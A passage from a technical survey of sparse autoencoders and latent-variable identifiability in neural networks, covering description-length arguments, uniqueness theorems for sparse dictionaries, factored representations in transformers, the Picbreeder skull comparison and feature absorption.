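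Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to the language model GPT-2. A published SAE with 25,000 units, about 65 of them active at a time, needs 7 bits for each active unit's strength and 14.6 for its name, or about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The sparsest alternative is a dictionary with one direction for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this code, but that figure multiplies the 7 bits of strength by the 1,999 bits of the name, whereas the formula adds them and gives 2,006. The SAE's code is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin. It also reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing, so the comparison is slightly unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues admit.

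The sparse extreme needs even fewer bits if the dictionary has to cover only recorded activations. Identifying one of a billion directions takes 30 bits, and adding its strength brings the total to 37 bits per token, far below the SAE's 1,405. But such a dictionary has to store a billion directions and is no use on new text. The bound reflects neither problem, so it rules out memorisation only if we test on fresh data or add the bits needed to store the dictionary.

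The same group also trained SAEs of different sizes on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Wide, very sparse SAEs learned units that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow, dense ones learned small dots and fragments. The SAE with the fewest bits was between these extremes, and its units looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would hope for composable units like these, but they were identified as strokes only by their appearance, and nobody knows the true variables of handwriting.

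Minimizing bits and maximizing sparsity can lead to different choices about whether to give a combination its own unit. For example, suppose two on-off variables, A and B, are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs. We could represent them with one unit each, or with three units that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "both". If we code each unit separately, a unit that fires with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average.

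- With two units the cost is 0.938 bits, and 0.20 units are active on average.
- With three units the cost is 0.954 bits, and 0.19 units are active on average.

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that sparsity always favours the three units, but in this example the two-unit code takes fewer bits. If A and B occur together on 9% of inputs instead of 1%, the two-unit code still takes 0.938 bits, while the three-unit code takes only 0.598. Minimising bits therefore gives a combination its own unit when it is common enough, which is sensible for compression. It also makes the shortest code depend on how often things happen to coincide in the data.

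In the toy world, the same formula gives a shorter code for whole objects than for parts. Coding the 20 parts, each active in a tenth of the pictures, takes 9.4 bits, while coding the 100 whole objects takes 8.1. Coding units one by one ignores the fact that colours exclude one another, as do shapes, so the code for the parts uses extra bits for both.

When features form a hierarchy, the description that takes the fewest bits can have more active variables. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate units for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits to encode, with 0.5 units active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose first sending whether the input mentions an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits, although 0.75 units are now active on average, and it keeps a single variable that is active for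 every animal.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active units should be the sum of their individual explanations. This is close to composability, and it rules out decoders in which units interact. But it doesn't distinguish between the two codes either, because an SAE's linear decoder meets it automatically, and so does a dictionary of whole objects, in which only one unit is active at a time.

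### Variance leaves the directions open

Even if we settle on the number of variables, we still have to ask whether the data determine which ones they are. Methods based only on variance cannot answer this. Suppose x = Dz, where the entries of z are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The covariance matrix of x, which lists how every pair of its coordinates varies together, is then DDᵀ. Now rotate the variables by any rotation matrix R, and undo the rotation in the dictionary:

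x = Dz = (DR)(Rᵀz).

The new variables Rᵀz are still uncorrelated with variance one, and the covariance of x is still DDᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity. This holds for every rotation R, and there are infinitely many.

Principal component analysis, the standard variance-based method, gives a definite answer only because it requires each direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones and to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. The true variables need not meet these requirements, and with superposition they cannot, because their directions are not all at right angles to each other.

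Sparsity can remove the freedom to rotate the latent variables. Suppose only one of two variables is active at a time, so the data lie on two crossing lines. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives every point except the origin two nonzero coordinates instead of one. Minimizing the number of nonzero coordinates therefore recovers the original axes, which the variance could not identify.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

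Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version. They assume that every data vector is a weighted sum of at most k of the m directions in a dictionary A. Their result needs two conditions.

1. Two different lists with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same vector. Because the difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, this amounts to saying that any 2k directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The name for this is the spark condition.
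2. Every set of k variables occurs together, in enough examples with different strengths.

Under these conditions, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data with at most k active at a time matches the original except for the order and individual scales of its directions. Earlier work required this second dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too, but that isn't necessary.

The case k = 2 shows how the proof identifies each direction as what different combinations have in common. Examples with "red" and "square" active at various strengths spread out over the plane containing both directions. In a rival dictionary with 20 directions, pairs of directions span only 190 planes. Given enough red squares, two that are not multiples of each other must lie in the same rival plane, and since two such vectors determine a plane, that rival plane is the red-square plane. By the same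 argument, the red-circle plane is also a rival plane. The two planes meet only along the "red" direction, so the rival dictionary must contain it too.

The theorem's guarantee can require a very large number of examples. If the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of every possible set of k variables are enough for a given dictionary. For 20 variables with two active, that is 3 × 190 = 570 examples. A fixed collection of lists that works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition needs up to 72,200. With 10,000 variables and 20 active, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets, so even the smaller formula gives nearly 10⁶³ examples. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that experiments with moderate compression succeed with fewer examples. The theorem guarantees that a solution is correct if an algorithm finds one, but it doesn't provide a method for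 finding it, and common algorithms can get stuck before they do.

The directions in a unique solution may not look meaningful, so an unreadable direction is no evidence that a dictionary is wrong. Hillar and Sommer describe sparse coding on image patches after a random matrix had halved their dimension. The learned directions looked like noise, but the activations matched those of a sparse code for the full images. Correlating the activations with the uncompressed patches recovered the familiar edge-like templates.

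The toy world does not satisfy the second condition, because "red" and "blue" never occur together. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that not every combination has to occur. Along with some regularity, it is enough that the combinations containing each variable have only that variable in common. For example, "red" occurs with ten shapes, and those ten pairs share only "red". If the directions of any two colours and any two shapes are linearly independent, and each of the 100 pairs occurs with more than 190 different ratios of colour strength to shape strength, the 20 directions are unique. They also show that with noisy data, the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise.

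The guarantee weakens quickly if we allow too many directions. In the toy world, a dictionary of 21 directions must still contain at least 11 of the true 20, and one of 22 must contain at least two. With 23, which is 15% too many, the theorem guarantees nothing. This matters in practice because anyone who fits an SAE to a language model has to guess the number of directions.

### Rivals with a different size

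These results compare dictionaries with the same description length. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both the dictionary size and the description length vary. They build on the framework of Garg and colleagues, which requires that the features can be recovered from the representation. They postulate a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts.

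1. **Sparse activity.** Every representation is exactly Az(x), where A has M directions of length one and z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative.
2. **Lower restricted isometry.** For some fixed γ > 0, every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. If we take v to be the difference between two sparse lists, this says that lists which differ clearly produce representations that differ clearly. The spark condition is the same requirement without the safety margin.

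The theorem adds a third assumption, richness. For every set of K variables, there must be inputs on which only variables from that set are active, and the strengths of those variables must vary enough that they don't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, for example, the strengths of "red" and "square" must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

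Theorem 1 then restricts every other dictionary that reproduces the representations exactly and satisfies the isometry condition for its own description length.

- If it has M directions and description length K, it is A itself with the directions in a different order.
- It cannot have a description length below K, however many directions it has.
- If it has fewer than M directions, some input needs at least 2K of them.

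The last item is surprising. With 10,000 variables and 20 active, removing a single direction would raise the description length from 20 to at least 40. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

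The theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries that use at least K directions, since one can always add a direction that is never active. But its isometry condition does exclude one natural kind of larger dictionary, which represents both whole objects and their parts. If we add a "red square" direction that is a weighted sum of the "red" and "square" directions, the three are linearly dependent and the condition fails. The previous section, however, gave reasons why representing both might be useful to a network.

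### How the proof works

Call the rival dictionary B, with m directions and description length k.

1. Choose any K of the original directions. Richness says that the data fill the K-dimensional space they span too thoroughly for a finite number of smaller slices to cover it. B has only finitely many sets of k directions, so a single one of those sets must span the whole space.
2. A K-dimensional space doesn't fit into the span of fewer than K directions, so k is at least K.
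3. If the sizes are equal, the spaces match exactly. Intersecting two of them that share only one original direction leaves a line, as with the red-square and red-circle planes. That line must be one of B's directions, and the rule against negative activations fixes its sign.
4. Suppose instead that k is less than 2K. Link each original direction to the directions in B that reproduce it. Any group of up to 2K original directions has links to at least as many directions in B, because the group is linearly independent. Any group of up to K fits inside one set of k directions, so it has links to at most 2K − 1.
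5. A new lemma about graphs shows that these two facts together let us pair every original direction with a different direction in B. So B has at least M directions, and a smaller dictionary must have k ≥ 2K.

The lemma extends Hall's marriage theorem, by which such a pairing exists if every group of any size has links to enough partners. For the lemma, checking the small groups is enough. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They supply formal proofs checked by the program Lean.

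### Where the toy world breaks the assumptions

In the original toy world, "red" and "square" have no strength of their own; they are just on or off. The part directions are then not unique. Choose any vector v, add it to all ten colour directions and subtract it from all ten shape directions. For a red square,

(red + v) + (square − v) = red + square,

and likewise for every other object, so no amount of data can reveal v. Richness fails because the only strengths that ever occur for "red" and "square" together are (1, 1), a single point on a single line.

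By contrast, if the part directions are linearly independent, the 100 whole-object vectors satisfy every condition of Theorem 1 when taken as the original dictionary, with M = 100 and K = 1. No two of them point the same way, and for K = 1 richness requires only that each variable be active at least once. The whole-object code is therefore the unique efficient one, and "red square" would count as atomic in this world. The part code has fewer directions, two of them active at a time. It is exactly at the factor of two that the theorem permits, so that factor cannot be raised in general.

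The conclusion changes when the strengths vary independently, for example when colours can be pale or vivid and shapes faint or sharp. A red square is now α·red + β·square. The trick with v leaves a remainder of (α − β)v, which vanishes only if the two strengths are equal. The whole-object code with one active variable is also no longer exact, because red squares now spread over part of a plane and one direction covers only a line. By the second step of the proof, no finite dictionary with one active variable can be exact.

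However, an approximate dictionary is easy to build. If "red" and "square" are at right angles, eight evenly spaced directions between them reproduce every red square to within 10% of its length. Doing the same for every combination gives a dictionary of 800 directions that covers the whole world at that accuracy, with one direction active at a time. SAEs always leave some error, so a theorem about exact reconstruction cannot by itself rule out that SAE training favors this solution.

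Even with independent strengths, the toy world does not satisfy the richness assumption, which applies to every pair of variables, because no object is both red and blue. Suppose that there are five "pigment" directions and that each of the ten colour directions mixes a different one of their ten possible pairs, in proportions that keep any four of the 20 part directions linearly independent. The 20 part directions then span only 15 dimensions, as they might under superposition. The five pigments and ten shapes form an exact dictionary of 15 directions, with three active for each object (two pigments and a shape). This dictionary is smaller than the original and has less than twice its description length, which would be impossible if the theorem's assumptions held. If two-coloured objects did occur, some would need four pigments, twice the number of colours.

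Size alone cannot settle whether the colours or the pigments are the real variables of this world. The pigment code has fewer directions, the colour code has fewer active, and the data contain none of the combinations that would make the pigment code larger. Many combinations are missing from language too. No text is about a bird and not about an animal, so "bird" and "animal" can never satisfy richness. Peng and colleagues show that in such cases the directions are not unique. One can subtract any multiple of the "animal" direction from the "bird" direction and compensate by raising the activation of "animal" whenever "bird" is active. Both variables are still active for the same inputs, but the "bird" direction is no longer fixed.

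Special arrangements such as the pigments are rare in a mathematical sense. Peng and colleagues also prove that for almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, with M larger than d and richness as before, an exact rival with M′ directions, where M′ is also larger than d, needs a description length of at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M.

With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, dropping a tenth of them would require at least 101 active variables on some input. If the original set needs 20, that is a fivefold increase rather than a doubling. This bound holds for almost every set of directions chosen at random, but training does not choose them at random. A network that benefits from reusing some directions could well learn others that are combinations of them.

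Theorem 1 also depends on its postulate. If a representation is exactly a sparse weighted sum of well-separated directions, and the combinations are rich enough, then no other equally economical set of variables can reproduce it. The theorem doesn't show that any trained network has such a representation, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They note that its conclusion is so strong that one could even take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different units. They respond with a second theorem, the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every variable and reproduce the data only approximately.

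## Does training lead networks to separate the latent variables?

The uniqueness theorems assume a representation that is already a sparse weighted sum of directions. A network instead starts from pixels or words, in which the latent variables are mixed nonlinearly, and training only lowers its error on some task. Lowering the error is not guaranteed to separate the variables, and unlabelled data alone provably cannot determine what they are.

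### Why unlabelled data are not enough

We cannot detect a rotation of the latent variables from variance alone, and sometimes we cannot detect it from the data at all. Suppose each picture is determined by two independent latent variables, brightness (z₁) and size (z₂), which are normally distributed with the same variance. The blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are then also independent and normally distributed. A generator that starts from the blends and converts them back to brightness and size before drawing would produce exactly the same pictures, so no number of pictures can show which pair generated them.

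If the mixing is linear, this problem arises only with bell curves, and the axes can be identified from other distributions, including sparse ones. With nonlinear mixing, the distribution no longer helps. We can transform each continuous variable so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the variables, and transform the results back to the original distributions. A nonlinear generator can undo all three steps and so produce the same data from the new variables.

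*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data. An inductive bias is anything that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Real methods have such biases, so the theorem doesn't show that they fail. In the paper's experiments, the methods achieved the properties they were trained to achieve, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

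They also found that more disentangled representations did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. This fits the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which separate variables helped only under narrow conditions.

### What labels add

Labels supply some of the missing information. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that ordinary classification training can recover latent variables up to a linear map. In the paper's model, d latent variables form a point z on a unit sphere, and the points of each class c scatter around a centre v_c in the sphere's version of a bell curve. A generator, which can be highly nonlinear, turns each point z into a distinct image x. The network computes a representation f(x) with d entries, and a linear classifier on top has one weight vector w_c for each class.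 The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

The core of the argument is short.

1. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of class c against class a as κ(v_c − v_a)·z, where κ measures how tightly the classes cluster. This is linear in z, however complicated the generator is.
2. The classifier's own log odds are (w_c − w_a)·f(x), up to a constant factor. At the lowest possible loss they must equal the true log odds for every pair of classes.
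3. If the differences between class centres cover all d dimensions, these equations make f(x) a linear function of z. That takes at least d + 1 classes.

The third step determines which variables the theorem covers. If the classes are shapes, and every shape comes in the same mixture of colours, the class centres do not differ in colour. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the representation to include colour.

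Training on many tasks widens the coverage in the same way. Suppose the network answers several yes-or-no questions about each input, and the log odds of "yes" to question t are a_t·z. An optimal linear readout w_t must then satisfy w_t·f(x) = a_t·z, so d questions with linearly independent vectors a_t determine z up to a linear map. Ten questions about shape would not help recover colour. The answers must also be partly random, because if every answer is certain, training determines only the boundary between "yes" and "no".

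Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data that met its assumptions. With 100 classes, the best linear map from the representation to the true variables reached an R² of 99.8% for five variables, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. When the classes clustered five times as tightly, the R² for five variables dropped to 65.5%. So practical training already falls short of full recovery at twenty variables, far fewer than a language model has to handle.

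The method did better on synthetic images than the theorem guarantees. An image network trained on 3D Shapes only to name the object's shape also encoded the object's size. A linear readout of size from the network correlated with the true size at 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout from raw pixels. Shape and size vary independently in this dataset, so the class labels carry no information about size and the network could have discarded it. However, the comparison did not include an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training. The tests on photographs did include untrained networks. Linear readouts from trained networks predicted most of the human-annotated factors better than chance, but readouts from untrained networks predicted some factors, such as unusual brightness, just as well. Reizinger and colleagues accept that these factors are probably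 not the true latent variables of photographs.

### What the linear map leaves undone

If a network learns the representation f(x) = Mz, where z is the vector of latent variables and M is an unknown invertible matrix, an ordinary linear readout works as well on f(x) as on z. But each activation may still be a mix of all the latent variables. "Recovered up to a linear map" therefore means that training has undone the generator's nonlinearity but may not have separated the variables.

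No stronger result than this follows from the theorem's assumptions, because they all still hold if we rotate z and the class centres together and let the generator undo the rotation.

Klindt and colleagues propose sparse coding as the next step, but the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries and the classification theorem assume different data. Points spread smoothly over a sphere almost never have a coordinate of exactly zero, so latent variables that satisfy the classification theorem are not sparse. The theorem also assumes that the network has one dimension per latent variable, which excludes superposition. Lachapelle and colleagues showed that tasks that each depend on only a few variables can also fix the axes, but this too requires an extra assumption about the world.

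### Five processes behind one stream of tokens

These theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) examined what training does find in a case where they knew the latent variables exactly. They ran five small random processes side by side. At every step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations had its own token, as if every coloured shape in the toy world had an arbitrary serial number. The network received only a stream of token numbers, such as 347, with no label showing that each stood for five symbols.

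To predict the next token, a network has to track what the past tokens imply about the current state of each process. If a process has three hidden states, this knowledge consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two numbers are enough to store it. Two of the processes have no finite list of hidden states, but their latent space is also three-dimensional, and two numbers are enough for them too. There are two natural ways to store this knowledge for all five processes.

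- A joint representation tracks every combination of states. The joint space has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, and because of the same constraint on the total, 242 of them can vary.
- A factored representation tracks each process separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

When the processes are independent, the ten numbers lose no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of five separate probabilities. This is the same choice as the one between whole objects and parts, except that here the parts need far fewer dimensions.

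Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on next-token prediction, mostly with eight-token sequences, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations. By this measure, a joint representation would need 135 dimensions and a factored one 10. The trained network needed 11. The main networks had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but a network with 480 dimensions, which had enough, also learned a factored representation.

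Before training, the activations needed about 100 dimensions. Early in training this fell below ten, then rose slightly and levelled off at 11. Even the token embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to tokens before further processing, changed from an unstructured cloud to a set with about 12 substantial dimensions. Separate symbols would need 12 dimensions, two for each of the three small alphabets and three for each of the two larger ones.

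### Do the processes have separate dimensions?

Processes could share dimensions even when the count is low, so Shai and colleagues measured each of the five separately. They varied one process while fixing the symbols of the other four, and subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting. They then pooled the remainders over many settings and counted the dimensions that held 95% of the variance. The five counts added up to 14, while the pooled data for all five processes needed 12. Before training, the sum was far larger than the pooled figure, so the processes must have shared most of their dimensions then.

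Matching counts show only that the subspaces share few directions, though the paper treats them as a sign that the subspaces are at right angles. Two lines at 45 degrees to each other span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do. A second measure, of overlap, does test for right angles. It is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular and one when the larger contains the smaller. Training reduced this overlap sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two leading dimensions of each subspace. The minor dimensions, which hold little of the variance, still overlapped.

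The result is therefore good evidence for composable variables but no evidence for sparse ones, because all five processes are active on every token. Within each process's plane, contexts with similar predictions lie close together, so the plane does not divide further into on-off features.

### When the processes are not independent

The network also separated the processes under one kind of dependence. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, in which the symbols of earlier processes changed the behaviour of later ones. The network again settled at about ten dimensions. A factored representation still loses no information in this case, because each token reveals all five symbols. Those symbols determine how each process affects the next, so the network can update its estimate of each process separately.

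Noise makes it impossible to track each process separately without losing information. In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, for values of ε up to 0.5. If a token's symbol for the first process is very unlikely, the token is probably a random replacement, so its symbols for the other four processes are weaker evidence too. The best estimate of one process's state therefore depends on the others, and tracking that dependence requires a larger representation.

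At every noise level, the activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten dimensions when ε was 0.05 or less. At higher noise levels they spread into more dimensions as training continued, but even at the highest level they ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

Shai and colleagues interpret the early collapse as an inductive bias towards factoring, even when factoring makes predictions less accurate. The collapse may have a simpler explanation, since any learner that picks up the largest gains first will go through a factored stage if the separate processes account for most of what is predictable and the links between them add only a small correction. Under both explanations, more training should make the representation less factored when the true variables are entangled.

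Recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, showed a weaker effect. A small one needed 10 dimensions, and one twice as wide needed about 16. Even a recurrent network large enough to hold the joint representation learned one closer to the factored representation.

### Variables that tend to occur together

In language and photographs, latent variables are correlated far more often than they are independent. The early theory of superposition mostly left this out. In the toy models of 2022, a network squeezes a list of variables f through a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore it. Each variable i has a direction wᵢ, and its restored value is

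f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other variables. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. When the variables are sparse and independent, interference is only noise, so the best arrangement keeps the directions far apart, and a negative bias bᵢ lets the ReLU cut off what remains.

Elhage and colleagues already noticed that correlation affects how training arranges variables. With enough room, training placed correlated variables at right angles. With less room, it placed them as close together as possible, and with too little even for that, it merged them into a single direction, their principal component. Variables that rarely occur together tended to interfere with each other, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

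*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that interference between correlated variables can help reconstruction. In an extreme case, "red" and "square" always occur together and the network has one dimension for both. If it encodes and decodes both variables with weight 1/√2, each reconstructed value is the average of "red" and "square". For a red square, both values are exactly 1, and half of each comes from interference. For a red circle, which never occurred in training, both values would be 1/2. The network reconstructs the combinations it was trained on accurately because it no longer keeps the two variables separate.

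This solution also uses smaller weights. Reading each variable separately requires directions of about length one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of variables. Projecting onto the main patterns of correlation reduces this sum to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 variables in 200 dimensions, the sum is fifty times smaller. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, therefore favours sharing when the variables are correlated. Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay, so it did not influence their results.

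Prieto and colleagues first tried twelve artificial variables arranged in a ring, with closer variables more strongly correlated. In fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the variables' directions in a circle. In six to ten dimensions, it mostly arranged them in opposite pairs, as the 2022 theory would predict. With twelve dimensions, each variable got its own.

They then trained a network on real text. Each example recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive records from Wikipedia articles, and the network had to compress this list and reconstruct it. With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters became weaker, but weight decay brought them back.

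The word "Beatles" is an example of this effect on a single variable. In ordinary text, the network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5. When one of these words was the only word in the input, its R² was close to zero. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the blocks that contained "Beatles". When the same context appeared without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed "Beatles", so the network was not simply inferring it from its neighbours. But a variable that the network can reconstruct only alongside its usual neighbours is not composable, because it does not keep its meaning in every combination.

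In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, even though their representations overlapped with those of other words. Another 4,073 words in the same model reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues point out that their setting is much simpler than a language model and that they cannot fully explain when each mechanism dominates.

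A task can also produce separate variables when the inputs have no correlations. In another experiment, a small network learned to say in which direction one American city lies from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. It saw each pair only once and never saw coordinates. Yet a linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with an R² of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the two coordinate directions and replaced the remaining dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their averages, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed just those two directions, it fell to 22%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. Each city takes part in many comparisons, and two coordinates per city are enough to answer all of them, so the network has much less to store than if it kept a separate answer for each pair.

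### Two networks that draw the same skull

The strongest challenge to the idea that good performance leads to good representations comes from networks that each draw a single picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The network computes one underlying quantity several times in disconnected pieces (fractured), and quantities that should be independent affect one another (entangled). The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which the network computes each quantity once and keeps it separate from the others.

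Their networks take the position of a pixel and output its colour, so running a network over all positions draws a picture. Each neuron's activations across those positions also form a picture, so everything the network computes can be viewed. The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred such pictures. Users saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked as parents, and got mutated offspring, whose networks had changed weights and occasionally new neurons and connections. There was no target, and one line of descent led to a skull.

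Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network to a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' outputs look identical, but their neurons show different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork with many more patterns, and the left and right sides match only at the final output.

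Changing one weight at a time makes the difference visible. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink, and the picture remains recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. The paper shows selected examples that present both networks favourably, and its database contains all the others.

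The trained network might contain the same variables along directions that do not line up with its neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also examined principal components and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation probably does not explain the disorder.

They attribute the difference to the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a face, so every later picture inherited it. Gradient descent was optimizing for the final image from the start, with no stage at which symmetry was useful in itself. They suggest that a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may similarly learn makeshift arithmetic as part of learning calculus, because it has no reliable general version to build on yet.

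The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues note that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may just have covered more cases with separate pieces. Behaviour cannot settle the question if errors count as evidence of fracture but correct answers do not count as evidence against it.

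The Othello model is a better example, because other researchers have examined its internal computation. They found that it updates the board with many narrow rules, some of which apply only when particular squares are occupied. Together, these rules produce the model's linear "mine or yours" feature. A network can thus represent a latent variable along one clean direction even if it computes that variable with many separate rules. The skulls therefore do not contradict the five-process experiment, which measured how the final activations were arranged, not how the network computed them.

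### How far the skull comparison reaches

The comparison differs from normal training because both networks draw one fixed picture. No skull in the training data has an open mouth or a closed eye, so "mouth width" is something people know about skulls rather than a latent variable of the data. Giving mouth width its own variable would not shorten the description of this single picture. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that the most compressed skull might not be able to wink. In the five-process data, by contrast, each process varies while the others take many different values, so a network that separates them predicts better with fewer dimensions.

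Unlike the trained network, the evolved one descends from a long series of pictures that people selected, and people tend to like symmetrical, recognisable things. Their choices in effect supplied the inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary. The skull may also not be typical, since it is a striking example among thousands of pictures on the site, although an earlier study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues found that well-organised networks were common there.

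The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent. When the same evolutionary algorithm had a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no human guidance, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the optimization method. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to compute symmetry only once. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the skull whether gradient descent is bad at separating variables or whether a single picture gives it no variables to separate.

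## Do sparse autoencoders recover latent variables that are known in advance?

In an ordinary network, nobody can check whether an SAE has found the true variables, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore test SAEs in settings where they can compare the learned units with a known answer. In one kind of test, they choose a set of directions, add together a few random ones to make each artificial activation vector, and train an SAE on many such vectors. In another, they take a real language model and pick a property of text that anyone can verify, such as a word's first letter.

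### Scoring a match

An SAE can get a variable's direction right and still switch it on for the wrong inputs, so direction and activity need separate scores.

Researchers compare learned directions with true ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They usually match each true direction to the closest learned one. Some similarity arises by chance. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given true direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. One learned direction can also be the closest match for several true ones, so a stricter method pairs learned and true directions one to one.

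The usual score for activity is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a unit's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of a variable's occurrences on which the unit fires. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose 90 inputs contain something red, and a unit fires on 60 inputs, 54 of which contain something red. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.72.

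Both scores need the list of true variables. On real networks, researchers often use explained variance instead, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Tests with known variables can show whether SAEs with high explained variance also recover those variables well.

In the first tests, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, built artificial activations with about twice as many true directions as dimensions. A simple SAE recovered nearly all of the directions, provided the L1 penalty and dictionary size were about right. SAEs ran into problems when researchers later used variables that depend on one another, and far more variables per dimension.

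### Absorption: a broad unit with holes in it

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on the first letters of words. A linear probe can read a word's first letter from a language model's activations, and the spelling shows whether the probe is right. They found units that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not activate on particular S words, such as "short". A narrower unit for "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. They called this "feature absorption".

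A small calculation shows that the sparsity rule rewards absorption. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The model represents "short" as p + c. We can ignore everything except p for the other S words.

| | Separate units | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first unit | p | p |
| Direction of the second unit | c | (p + c)/√2 |
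| Active on "short" | both | second only |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption reproduces every word just as well with less activity, so its loss is lower. A one-layer encoder can implement it because the first unit only has to compute ReLU((p − c)·x), which is 1 on the other S words and 0 on "short".

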